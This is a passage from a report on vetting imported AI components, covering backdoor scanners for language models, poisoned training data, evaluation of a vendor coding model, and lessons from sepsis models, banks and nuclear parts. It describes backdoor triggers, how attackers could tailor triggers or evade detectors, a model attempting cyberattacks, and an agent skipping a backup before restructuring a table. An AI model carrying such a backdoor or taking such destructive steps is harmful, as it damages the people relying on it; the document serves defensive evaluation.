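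The success rate varied widely between models. Half of the chains worked on Qwen-3, one in 20 on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. Running more chains would therefore help with some models and might never help with others, whereas 20 chains would find a backdoor about 99% of the time if every chain had the same 19.2% chance of success.

The precision also depends on the share of models with backdoors, which was half in this experiment. One of the six clean models raised a false alarm. If that rate held on a hub where one model in 100 has a backdoor, only about 5% of the flagged models would have one. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms without missing any of the five models, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so it needs checking on new models.

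The experiment was also a fairly easy test of the method. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and many triggers were ordinary phrases, such as "delete all files", that can come up by chance in a conversation. The models printed the attack's name, whereas the company's coding model would more likely produce a subtle flaw that a simple text search can't recognise. The method is still worth running as a first check because it takes little effort and an alarm would give the company a specific message to investigate.

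Some services also return the probability a model assigns to each possible next token. BAIT, an earlier scanner that Hasan and Hossain describe, uses these probabilities to search for the attacker's intended output without knowing the trigger. It looks for sequences that the model continues with unusual confidence whatever the prompt.

BAIT's developers tested the detector on 153 models and reported an average AUC of 0.98. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

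Another approach is to test the component with a fixed set of suspicious phrases, called a probe battery. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested this on 34 adapters for a small Qwen model whose task was to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Thirty of the adapters had a backdoor that made them accept a malicious prompt if it began with a citation of a certain internet standard (an RFC). Those thirty were still around 95% accurate on ordinary prompts, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the backdoor.

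Lelle put each phrase in front of known malicious prompts and measured how often the adapter called them harmless. One score was the average rate across all phrases, and the other was the gap between the highest rate and that average. Both scores had an AUC of 1.000 when the phrases included other RFC citations, even without the exact trigger. Without any RFC citations, the AUC fell to about 0.92, and the scores caught 25 and 26 of the 30 backdoored adapters. The backdoors they missed were all among the less reliable ones.

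Only four of the adapters were clean, and Lelle set the thresholds so that none of them would raise an alarm. The absence of false alarms is therefore very weak evidence of how many an importer would get. The thresholds carried over to a larger Qwen model and to a small Llama model. But when Lelle used a trigger made of common English words, the backdoor did not respond to any other kind of phrase in the battery, and the gap score failed completely unless the battery included something close to the trigger.

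### Tests that need the weights

An importer who has the weights can sometimes find signs of a backdoor without running the model. Lelle measured how much the size of an adapter's changes varies across parts of the model. This statistic separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones, including those the probes had missed, and took less than a second to compute.

The test was much less reliable on other models and adapter sizes. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.65 because random differences between training runs had a larger effect than the backdoor. The threshold also failed on adapters of other sizes for the original model, missing every backdoor in the smaller adapters and flagging every clean larger adapter. To know what is normal, an importer would need known clean adapters of the same size for the same base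 model.

If the supplier made a model by fine-tuning a public one, the importer can compare the two. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most, and translates each direction into a ranked list of tokens. For example, if a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of the lists.

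The method put a token naming the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, which covered five backdoors in different versions. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to read the lists and guess which words are suspicious, and a model fine-tuned for coding will presumably have many lists full of harmless programming terms.

Comparison with control models, trained on the same prompts with normal answers, showed that two apparent detections were ordinary effects of fine-tuning. An attacker who knows which comparison an importer uses can prepare for it, and none of the methods withstood both of the evasions tested. Importers can make evasion harder by using two methods that use different evidence, such as the weights and the outputs.

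In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) combined several kinds of evidence in one scanner and ran it on 22 model files, five of which had backdoors. The scanner labelled four of the five "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious". A scanner like this could help an investigator decide what to examine first, but an importer couldn't use it to admit a model, because it cleared none of the clean files.

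### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models:

- The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable.
- The model has memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor, and may repeat them if someone prompts it with the special markers that normally structure a chat.
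- Variations on the trigger also work.

The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out recurring fragments, and ranks them as possible triggers by scoring each one against the three tendencies. It needs the model's weights, but no extra training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. The importer can check a result by adding the suggested trigger to some ordinary tasks. If the model's behaviour changes, the importer has proof of a backdoor rather than just a suspicious score.

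Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It says the scanner is effective and has a low rate of false alarms, but its announcement gives no figures. The scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. Insecure code, the company's main worry, is harder to detect because it can take many forms. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor of this kind.

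Triggers based on a topic may be harder still to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model leaks its poisoned training data. Prompts that showed an obsession with Harry Potter triggered the backdoor. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the scanner's first step on a single backdoor, so it doesn't show how often the complete scanner fails.

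### What the software company can use

The software company has its model's weights, so it can run most of these tests. A company using a hosted model could run only the tests in the first three rows of the table, and the second only if the supplier provided probabilities.

| Test | What the importer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding outputs back | Text access and a way to recognise harmful output | Some models never reach the trigger |
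| Looking for unusually confident output | The probabilities of the model's next tokens | Suited to backdoors with a fixed output |
| Probe battery | Text access, test inputs with known answers, and clean examples to set the threshold | Triggers unlike any of the probes |
| Adapter weight statistic | The adapter's weights and clean adapters for the same base model | Needs a new threshold for each base model and adapter size |
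| Comparison with the base model | The weights of both models | Someone has to interpret the lists of tokens |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's weights | Varied outputs and topic triggers |

The company has to know the base model to make the comparison, so it should first check that most of the weights are close to those of the model the supplier named.

The importer can then run the fine-tuned model and its base model on the same tasks, scan all the code for security holes, and look for tasks on which only the fine-tuned model does badly. This would not reveal a backdoor already in the base model. But many more people use and study a popular base model than an obscure derivative, so someone is more likely to have noticed a problem in the base model.

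The company could also build a set of tests from its own work. An attacker targeting this company would probably choose a trigger that appears in its files, such as the name of a library, a product or a customer. The company can give the model pairs of tasks that differ only in one such name and compare the code it writes. This would also help the company notice the customer-dependent weaknesses that Luria found in Qwen3-Coder. A few hundred names with 20 tasks each would require several thousand runs, and an automated scanner can check the resulting code.

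If any of these tests finds a working trigger, the company should reject the model. If none does, the company has ruled out some of the cruder backdoors. How useful that is depends on who might want to attack the company.

### Imported training data

The company may also download a dataset, for example to fine-tune the model further on its own database language. It will probably first use a program to screen the data for malicious code, harmful instructions and similar content.

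A screen that looks only for harmful instructions can miss data that makes a model's behaviour worse. In Lelle's experiments, a small fraction of poisoned examples was enough to give an adapter a reliable backdoor. The clean data also contained malicious prompts, because the adapter had to learn to recognise them, so this screen couldn't have told the poisoned examples from the rest.

If the company uses a publicly available screening program, an attacker can also prepare for the screen by running the data through a copy of the program before publishing it.

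Importing a dataset has one advantage over importing a finished model, because the importer has access to the training examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention two established techniques that need this access, spectral signatures and activation clustering. Both search a model's internal representations of the examples for a group that stands apart from the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that defences like spectral signatures would probably catch backdoors that come from poisoned data. Neither technique is likely to help much with data that makes a model behave worse in general, because there may be no separate group to find.

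The company therefore also needs to test what the data does to a model. It can fine-tune one copy with the imported data and another with data it already trusts, then compare their answers on a wide range of questions, including some unrelated to databases. Ideally, the company would put the new training into a separate adapter. Tanveer points out that this can make a model easier to inspect and the change easier to remove. If a problem appears months later, the company can take the adapter out and still have the original model.

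## Testing competence on the importer's own tasks

A coding model with no backdoor may still be bad at the software company's work. Suppose the supplier tested its model on its own programming problems, with its own prompts and software, and honestly reports that the model solved 90% of them. The company has a fifteen-year-old codebase, programmers who write terse tickets, and an agent that has to find the right file before it can edit it. Any of these differences could lower the score.

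The best evidence on how often such claims fail comes from medicine, where hospitals record what later happens to each patient. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) expect a medical model's accuracy to vary because patients and measurement procedures differ and change over time. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies that tested models on outside data. Most models did worse on that data, and in almost a quarter of the studies the score fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

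How people use the output also matters. Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, mention a decision-support tool that reduced deaths from sepsis in one setting and had no effect in another.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis from Epic, a maker of medical-record software. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes.

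In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records. They used 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5.

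With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight people to find one case. The model added little to what doctors already knew, as it picked out only 183 patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic based its figures on sepsis cases identified from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what to count. An importer should therefore find out what the supplier counted as a success. The supplier of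 the coding model may count a problem as solved when the code passes a few automatic tests, while the company needs changes that its programmers would accept.

A later University of Michigan study, described in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model couldn't tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection.

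Michigan's result did not hold everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies of the original model. Epic's claim was accurate at the best of these sites, and a hospital there that rejected the model because of Michigan's figure would have misjudged how well it performed on its own patients.

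### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. It did better than the original at every site, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported.

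| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds differ more than the AUCs do. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. The AUC would not have revealed this problem, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, regardless of the threshold.

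The estimated workload also depends on which alerts count as correct. Over a whole hospital stay, staff at Michigan would have to respond to about 8 alerts for each correct one. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, the number rises to 69, compared with 24 at Emory.

These results may somewhat overstate the new model's accuracy. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of the cases at Michigan. The new model's alerts were also already live and could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy, although sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

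In August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, on the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Recurring local validation

The usual remedy for an unreliable claim about a model is external validation, in which researchers test the model on data from somewhere other than where its developers built it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that passing such a test at one or a few sites is little evidence of how the model will perform at the next. They give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Patients and care differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that equally good performance in all three would need explaining.

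One proposal is recurring local validation, in which each site tests the model before using it and repeats the test at intervals. The site first tests the model on historical records, if it has them. It then runs the model in silent mode (a shadow run), recording the output without using it in patient care, and compares that output with what happened to the patients. The site can use the same data to fine-tune the model.

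Youssef and colleagues are right that a local test shows whether a model works at the hospital that would use it. But they go too far in saying that local testing should replace external validation, because external results can help a hospital quickly decide which models to test. A hospital has little reason to spend months testing a model that has already failed at five similar hospitals.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran such a test at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, before deciding whether to use the second version of Epic's sepsis model. They trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the model couldn't influence the outcomes used to judge it.

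For the same hospitals, patients and scores, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis was used. A hospital therefore has to decide which definition matters for its purpose before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one that gives the highest AUC.

The model also performed worse on patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning would matter more. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for these patients. Two thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and they presumably raised the overall figure because most were easy to recognise as low-risk.

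### Hospital guidance and the cost of testing

The Joint Commission (the main US accreditor of hospitals) and CHAI (an industry coalition) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. It advises hospitals to ask how the vendor tested a tool and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample that represents the setting where it will be used. It also advises hospitals to keep testing after deployment, and to check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools for paperwork.

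In June 2026 the Joint Commission (2026) added a voluntary certification for hospitals that can show they have such processes. The certification does not cover AI products themselves, so a certified hospital still has to judge each tool. The American College of Radiology is starting a similar programme for radiology facilities, with 10 pilot sites in 2027, as Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

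Many hospitals don't do this testing. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, 61% of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models check accuracy locally and 44% check for bias, with much lower rates at rural hospitals and those in poor areas. Gulamali and colleagues object that if regulators simply required local validation, hospitals without the staff and data would have to do without AI. Joint Commission leaders said they designed their certification to work for small rural clinics too (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*), but certification doesn't supply the staff to run the tests.

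Local testing takes effort, though perhaps less than it seems. Scientific American reports that Stanford needed eight to ten months and 115 hours of work to audit two models. That is less than three weeks of one person's time, so the work itself can't explain most of the delay. Robert Califf was more pessimistic when he headed the US Food and Drug Administration. Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025) quotes him as doubting that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm used in clinical care. The sepsis studies show that large hospital groups can at least measure accuracy, but they don't show whether the alerts save lives, which is much harder to establish.

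Gulamali and colleagues want public money for "hubs", such as university hospitals, that would help smaller hospitals test and monitor their tools. They cite a similar programme for electronic medical records, which 89% of participating practices had adopted by 2014, compared with 58% of others. The practices that joined may already have been keener, so the programme probably caused only part of the gap. Still, paying for help seems better than exempting small hospitals, because a rural hospital is likely to differ more from the places where the supplier tested its model.

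### Vendor models in banks

Bank supervisors had faced the same problem earlier, because banks buy models for decisions such as who gets a loan. In guidance from 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to obtain the vendor's test results and an account of the model's limitations, and then to validate their own use of the model. Because vendors often keep their code secret, the regulators suggested that banks rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, and on comparing the model with others. They also expected banks to check the model's predictions against what later happened to their own customers, and to plan for the vendor withdrawing the model.

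Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar expectations since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to work out how much capital they need. These regulators let a bank buy a model it can't fully inspect, but hold the bank responsible for showing that the model works on the bank's own business. An importer of a hosted AI model is in a similar position.

### Testing the coding model

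The software company can run its own test in six steps:

1. Define the task and the errors it can't accept. The task might be to turn a ticket into a code change that a programmer would merge. Deleting customer records would be unacceptable however good the rest of the work was.
2. Set the thresholds before running anything. Otherwise the company may talk itself into accepting whatever score it gets.
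3. Collect cases the model hasn't seen. Recent private tickets are best, because an older public one may have been in the training data along with its solution. Tickets used to improve the prompt don't count as unseen either.
4. Give the same cases to the current system, whether that is another model or the programmers themselves. If possible, the reviewers shouldn't know who wrote which code.
5. Examine the subgroups that matter, such as old and new parts of the codebase. It is best to choose them in advance, because among 20 arbitrary groups one or two will probably look bad by chance.
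6. Record the result with the model's digest, the prompt, the settings, the version of the agent software and the tickets, so that someone else can repeat the test.

The company should test the model in the configuration it will use. If the agent will have a search tool and a limit of ten minutes per ticket, it should have both during the test.

### What 164 out of 200 means

Suppose the company gives the model 200 tickets and its reviewers accept 164 of the changes, which is 82%. The supplier claimed 90%. To find out whether the gap could be bad luck, the company can calculate the standard error of its result:

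√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.027

The 95% confidence interval, about 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from roughly 77% to 87% and excludes the claimed 90%. If the model's true success rate on such tickets were 90%, the company would see 164 or fewer successes less than 0.1% of the time. The calculation assumes that the tickets are a fair sample of the company's work and independent of each other. Two hundred tickets about the same faulty module would be much weaker evidence.

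The result shows only that the supplier's figure doesn't apply to the company's tickets, not that the supplier lied. The figure may also be imprecise. If it came from 100 problems, its own margin of error is about six percentage points.

The result also does not settle whether to admit the model. If the company required a success rate of at least 80%, the measured 82% would pass but the lower end of the interval would not. The company therefore has to decide in advance which of the two must meet the threshold. If it chooses the lower end, the model would have needed 170 successes out of 200.

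The comparison with the current system may matter more than the supplier's claim. Suppose the company's existing model solved 150 of the same tickets. The new model solved 26 that the old one failed, and failed 12 that the old one solved. The other 162 tickets don't help compare them. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 12 would occur only about 3% of the time, so the new model is probably better, even though it fell well short of its advertised score.

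The subgroups could change the decision again. Perhaps the model got 126 of 140 tickets right on the newer code, which is 90%, but only 38 of 60 on the old code, which is 63%. The supplier's claim would then be accurate for the newer code but badly wrong for the old code, and the company could restrict the model to the newer code. With only 60 tickets, the interval for the old code is wide, from about 51% to 76%, but even its upper end is below the required 80%.

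The importer should count unacceptable errors separately. Even if none of the 200 changes would have destroyed data, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of such errors, which is far too high.

### GitLab's validation process

GitLab, which runs a software development platform, has published its process for evaluating models for its AI features. A central team measures speed, hardware needs and scalability, while the team responsible for each feature builds that feature's test set and decides whether to use the model. This division is sensible because the people who build a feature for fixing vulnerabilities, for example, know best what a good fix looks like.

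Each validation report compares the new model with the ones GitLab already runs. It covers typical response times and the slowest 5% and 1% of responses, and sorts the cost into three bands: similar to the current model, two to five times as much, or more than that. Each feature has its own quality scores, such as the accuracy of code suggestions or the correctness of vulnerability fixes. The legal team must approve the model separately.

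GitLab aims to finish evaluating a model within 5 business days if it comes from an existing vendor and 15 if it comes from a new one. It also has a five-day procedure for urgent cases involving open-source models. Staff first run a quick check on a fixed set of prompts and review the vendor's terms, then spend the next two days on fuller tests and decide on the fifth day. A company can work this fast only if it already has the test sets, so most of the software company's effort will go into its first evaluation.

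The published process sets no pass marks for quality, so a team under pressure to launch a feature could look at the scores first and then decide they are good enough.

### Skills written for another agent

The database skill needs its own test, because its author probably developed it with a different model and different agent software. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, sorts skills partly by whether a different model can use them. Written instructions are portable in this sense. Code is portable only to models that can call the same software environment, and a skill stored as an adapter works only with a compatible base model.

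But a model that can read a skill may still not do the job well. Li cites a benchmark, SkillFlow-Bench, in which models could use skills often without benefiting much from them. The survey's classification also doesn't measure how much performance drops when a skill moves from one agent to another, so the company can't use it to predict a success rate.

Such a move could go wrong if the skill relies on a tool that the company's agent doesn't have. The skill's instructions might tell the agent to make a backup with that tool before restructuring a table. A cautious model would stop and ask, but another might skip the backup and restructure the table anyway. The skill's author would never have seen this failure, because the author's agent had the tool.

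The company can test for this on a copy of its database. It should run the same set of changes with and without the skill, using its own model and agent software, and compare the tables before and after to check that no rows have disappeared. If the results are poor, repeating a few tasks with the model the author used would help show whether the skill is faulty or just doesn't suit the company's model. A skill that makes no difference isn't worth admitting, since it would add scripts and permissions without making the agent better at its job.

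## Deciding how much local testing is enough

The software company could test its coding model for a year and still not be certain about it. Testing takes staff time, so the company has to decide when to stop. That depends on how likely a fault was before testing, how often the test would catch it, and how much damage it would do. Provenance mainly affects the first of these, so the company can combine it with the test results in one calculation.

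### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 components from unknown uploaders has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 100,000 from makers whose identity and signature the company has verified. Suppose also that the company's test catches 60% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean components.

Out of 100,000 components from unknown uploaders, 100 would have a backdoor. The test would catch 60 of these and miss 40. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean components. Of the 98,941 components that passed, 40 (about 1 in 2,500) would have a backdoor. Of the 1,059 that were flagged, 60 (about 6%) would have one.

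Bayes' theorem gives the same results directly. If p is the share of components with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

P(backdoor, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P(backdoor, given a failure) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

If a verified maker's component passes the test, the risk that it has a backdoor falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 250,000. If it fails, the risk rises to about 1 in 1,700, which is still lower than the risk for an untested component from an unknown uploader.

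Suppose a backdoor would cost the company $10 million. The test prevents an expected loss of p × d × $10 million, which is $6,000 for the unknown uploader's component and $60 for the verified maker's. This assumes that the company investigates every failure and correctly identifies the real backdoors. Although most failures are false alarms, the company can't ignore them, because admitting an unknown uploader's component that had failed would carry an expected loss of more than $500,000.

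### When the conclusion changes

Suppose the test costs $1,000 to run and each false alarm costs $5,000 to investigate. If 1% of components trigger false alarms, investigations add about $50 per component, for a total of $1,050. The test is well worth running on the unknown uploader's component, but not on the verified maker's.

| Backdoors the test catches | Risk after a pass, unknown uploader | Expected loss prevented, unknown uploader | Expected loss prevented, verified maker |
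|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,100 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 30% | 1 in 1,400 | $3,000 | $30 |
| 60% | 1 in 2,500 | $6,000 | $60 |
| 90% | 1 in 9,900 | $9,000 | $90 |
| 99% | 1 in 99,000 | $9,900 | $99 |

For the unknown uploader's component, the test pays for itself only if it catches at least about 10.5% of backdoors. For the verified maker's component, no detection rate would justify the test, because even a perfect one would prevent an expected loss of only $100. Even a free test would barely be worthwhile at a 60% detection rate, since it would save $60 but false alarms would cost $50. Testing the verified maker's component would pay for itself if a backdoor could cost more than $175 million, as it might at a large bank.

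Instead of testing the unknown uploader's component, the company may be able to find a similar one from a verified maker. If the test catches 60% of backdoors, the unknown uploader's component is still about 40 times as likely to have a backdoor after passing as the verified maker's untested component. The test would have to catch about 99% of backdoors to make the two equally safe. If both components do the job equally well, the company should use the verified maker's.

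Nobody knows what share of components have backdoors, and published detection rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the trigger. But the company only has to judge whether a backdoor is likely enough to justify the test. With a 60% detection rate and $10 million at stake, the test is worth its cost if the chance of a backdoor is above about 1 in 5,700. For a model that comes from an obscure account and would have access to customer records, the chance may well be higher than that. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million should test more than this calculation would justify, because expected losses understate the danger to it.

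A second test helps only if it can catch backdoors that the first one missed. When a component from an unknown uploader has already passed one test, a second test whose errors are independent of the first's reduces the expected loss by about another $2,400. If the second test checks for the same signs as the first, it will miss the same backdoors and prevent almost no further loss.

Cutting the component's permissions can be cheaper than either test. If removing the database skill limited the worst likely result to a $50,000 repair, the backdoor test would prevent an expected loss of only $30, even for the unknown uploader's model.

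### Why competence comes out differently

Backdoors are presumably rare, but components that don't suit the job are common, even from honest and well-known makers. Suppose that 30% of the unknown uploaders' models and 20% of the verified makers' models are unsuitable for the company's tickets. Suppose also that the company would waste $50,000 of its programmers' time before it noticed that a model was unsuitable, and that a test on 200 tickets would catch 90% of the unsuitable models. The test would then prevent an expected loss of $13,500 for each model from an unknown uploader and $9,000 for each model from a verified maker. If it costs $5,000 to run, it is worth running on both.

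Verifying who made the component cut the value of the backdoor test to a hundredth of what it was, but cut the value of the competence test by only a third. A signature and a good reputation are evidence of the maker's honesty and care, but only weak evidence of how well a model will perform in a new setting, as Michigan Medicine found with Epic's first sepsis model.

Competence tests are also easier to interpret, because an unsuitable model fails on ordinary tasks. An importer with a small testing budget and a component from a trusted maker should therefore spend most of that budget on competence tests.

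### Relying on someone else's tests

A test that isn't worthwhile for one importer can be worthwhile if many share it. If 1,000 companies use the same component from a verified maker, and each would lose $10 million to a backdoor, one shared test prevents a total expected loss of $60,000. Popular components from well-known makers are therefore good candidates for joint testing, even though few importers have reason to test them for backdoors on their own.

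A tester can pass on its results in a signed attestation that gives the component's digest. SLSA also describes a shorter form, the verification summary attestation. A verifier examines several kinds of attestation about a component, such as its build record and vulnerability scans, decides whether they meet its rules, and signs a single summary of the result. Importers then check the summary rather than all the evidence behind it, which saves a lot of work. Few organisations can re-verify every attestation for everything they depend on. But a pass means little unless the importer knows which rules the verifier applied.

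The value of a signed pass also depends on who signed it. If the only tester is the supplier, a dishonest supplier will report a pass whatever the test found, so the pass is no evidence that the component is clean and the risk stays at 1 in 1,000. An independent tester's pass lowers the risk as much as the importer's own test would, if the tester used the same method on the same files. Some doubt about the tester raises the risk only slightly. If there is a 10% chance that the tester signed a pass without running the test, the effective detection rate falls from 60% to 54%, and the risk after a pass is about 1 in 2,150 instead of 1 in 2,500.

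Judging the quality of an outside test is harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has published a report on how its members use outside assessors. Some assessors repeat the developer's tests, which can reveal scoring mistakes or show that a small change in a prompt alters the result. Repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts, and the Forum acknowledges that both are often difficult to get. Other assessors use their own methods, but their results are hard to compare because the field has no common technical standards.

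The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and its report largely leaves them to decide when an assessment is appropriate. The report also covers only severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and not general performance. An importer could read an excellent assessment of this kind and still not know whether the model would be useful for its own work.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

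Suppose the software company is also considering Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The company might hope that these government tests could replace its own.

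The institutes tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

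The other test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The network was easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

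These results help a government judge whether a new open-weight model will make cyberattacks easier. The company can't use them to answer any of its four questions about authenticity, safe loading, backdoors and competence. The model's score, whether high or low, isn't a reason to admit or reject it as a programmer.

The institutes also tested the model before Moonshot released the weights, so the results aren't tied to the digest of any file the company could download. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had said it intended to retest the model once the weights were public.

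The assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network when directed to and given initial access. The company therefore shouldn't count on the model to refuse instructions that an attacker slips into a support ticket, which is a good reason to keep the agent away from any machine it doesn't need.

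### Whether signed evaluations remove the choice

A signed evaluation is both a test result and a provenance record, so it may seem to remove the need to choose between them. The importer could learn from a single check what the component is, which tests it passed and who ran them.

An importer can rely on another laboratory's results for questions that have the same answer everywhere. A file that contains known malware contains it on every machine, so a competent laboratory's result for a file with the same digest is as good as the importer's own. It may well be better, because the laboratory can afford equipment and specialists that the importer can't. The same is true of a long search for backdoors in the weights.

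But the importer still has to decide whether to trust the laboratory, much as it would otherwise have had to decide whether to trust the supplier. The signature does not show that the test could have found the fault. SLSA similarly separates evidence from policy, in that an attestation records what happened and the importer's rules determine whether that is good enough.

Other questions depend on the company's own tickets, old code and exact combination of model, skill and permissions, which no outside laboratory has. The company could hire a laboratory to test with these, but that would be local evaluation done by a contractor. Signed evaluations can therefore save importers a lot of duplicated work in checking for malware and backdoors, but much less in testing competence.

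### How nuclear plants accept ordinary parts

Operators of nuclear power plants have made a similar decision for decades. They need parts for safety systems, such as relays and valves, but many manufacturers don't run the quality programme that US nuclear rules require. An operator can still use an ordinary commercial part if it first puts the part through commercial-grade dedication. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this process in its manual for inspectors, *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*.

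The buyer first works out what the part has to do for safety and how it could credibly fail. From this it derives the part's critical characteristics, which are the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the part will do its job. For each one, the buyer chooses a way to verify it and sets the criteria for acceptance. There are four acceptance methods:

| Method | What the buyer does | A limit in the NRC's guidance | Nearest equivalent for an AI component |
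|---|---|---|---|
| Special tests and inspections | Tests the part after delivery | Checking the part number and certificates is not enough | File inspection and local evaluation |
| Survey of the supplier | Examines how the supplier controls quality in practice | Not sufficient alone if those controls are undocumented or ineffective | A review of how the supplier trains and builds its models |
| Source verification | Watches the part being made or tested | Needs a documented plan and a technically skilled inspector | Observing the training, or a trusted platform's record of it |
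| Performance record | Relies on how the part or supplier has done before | Should be combined with at least one other method | The maker's record with earlier components |

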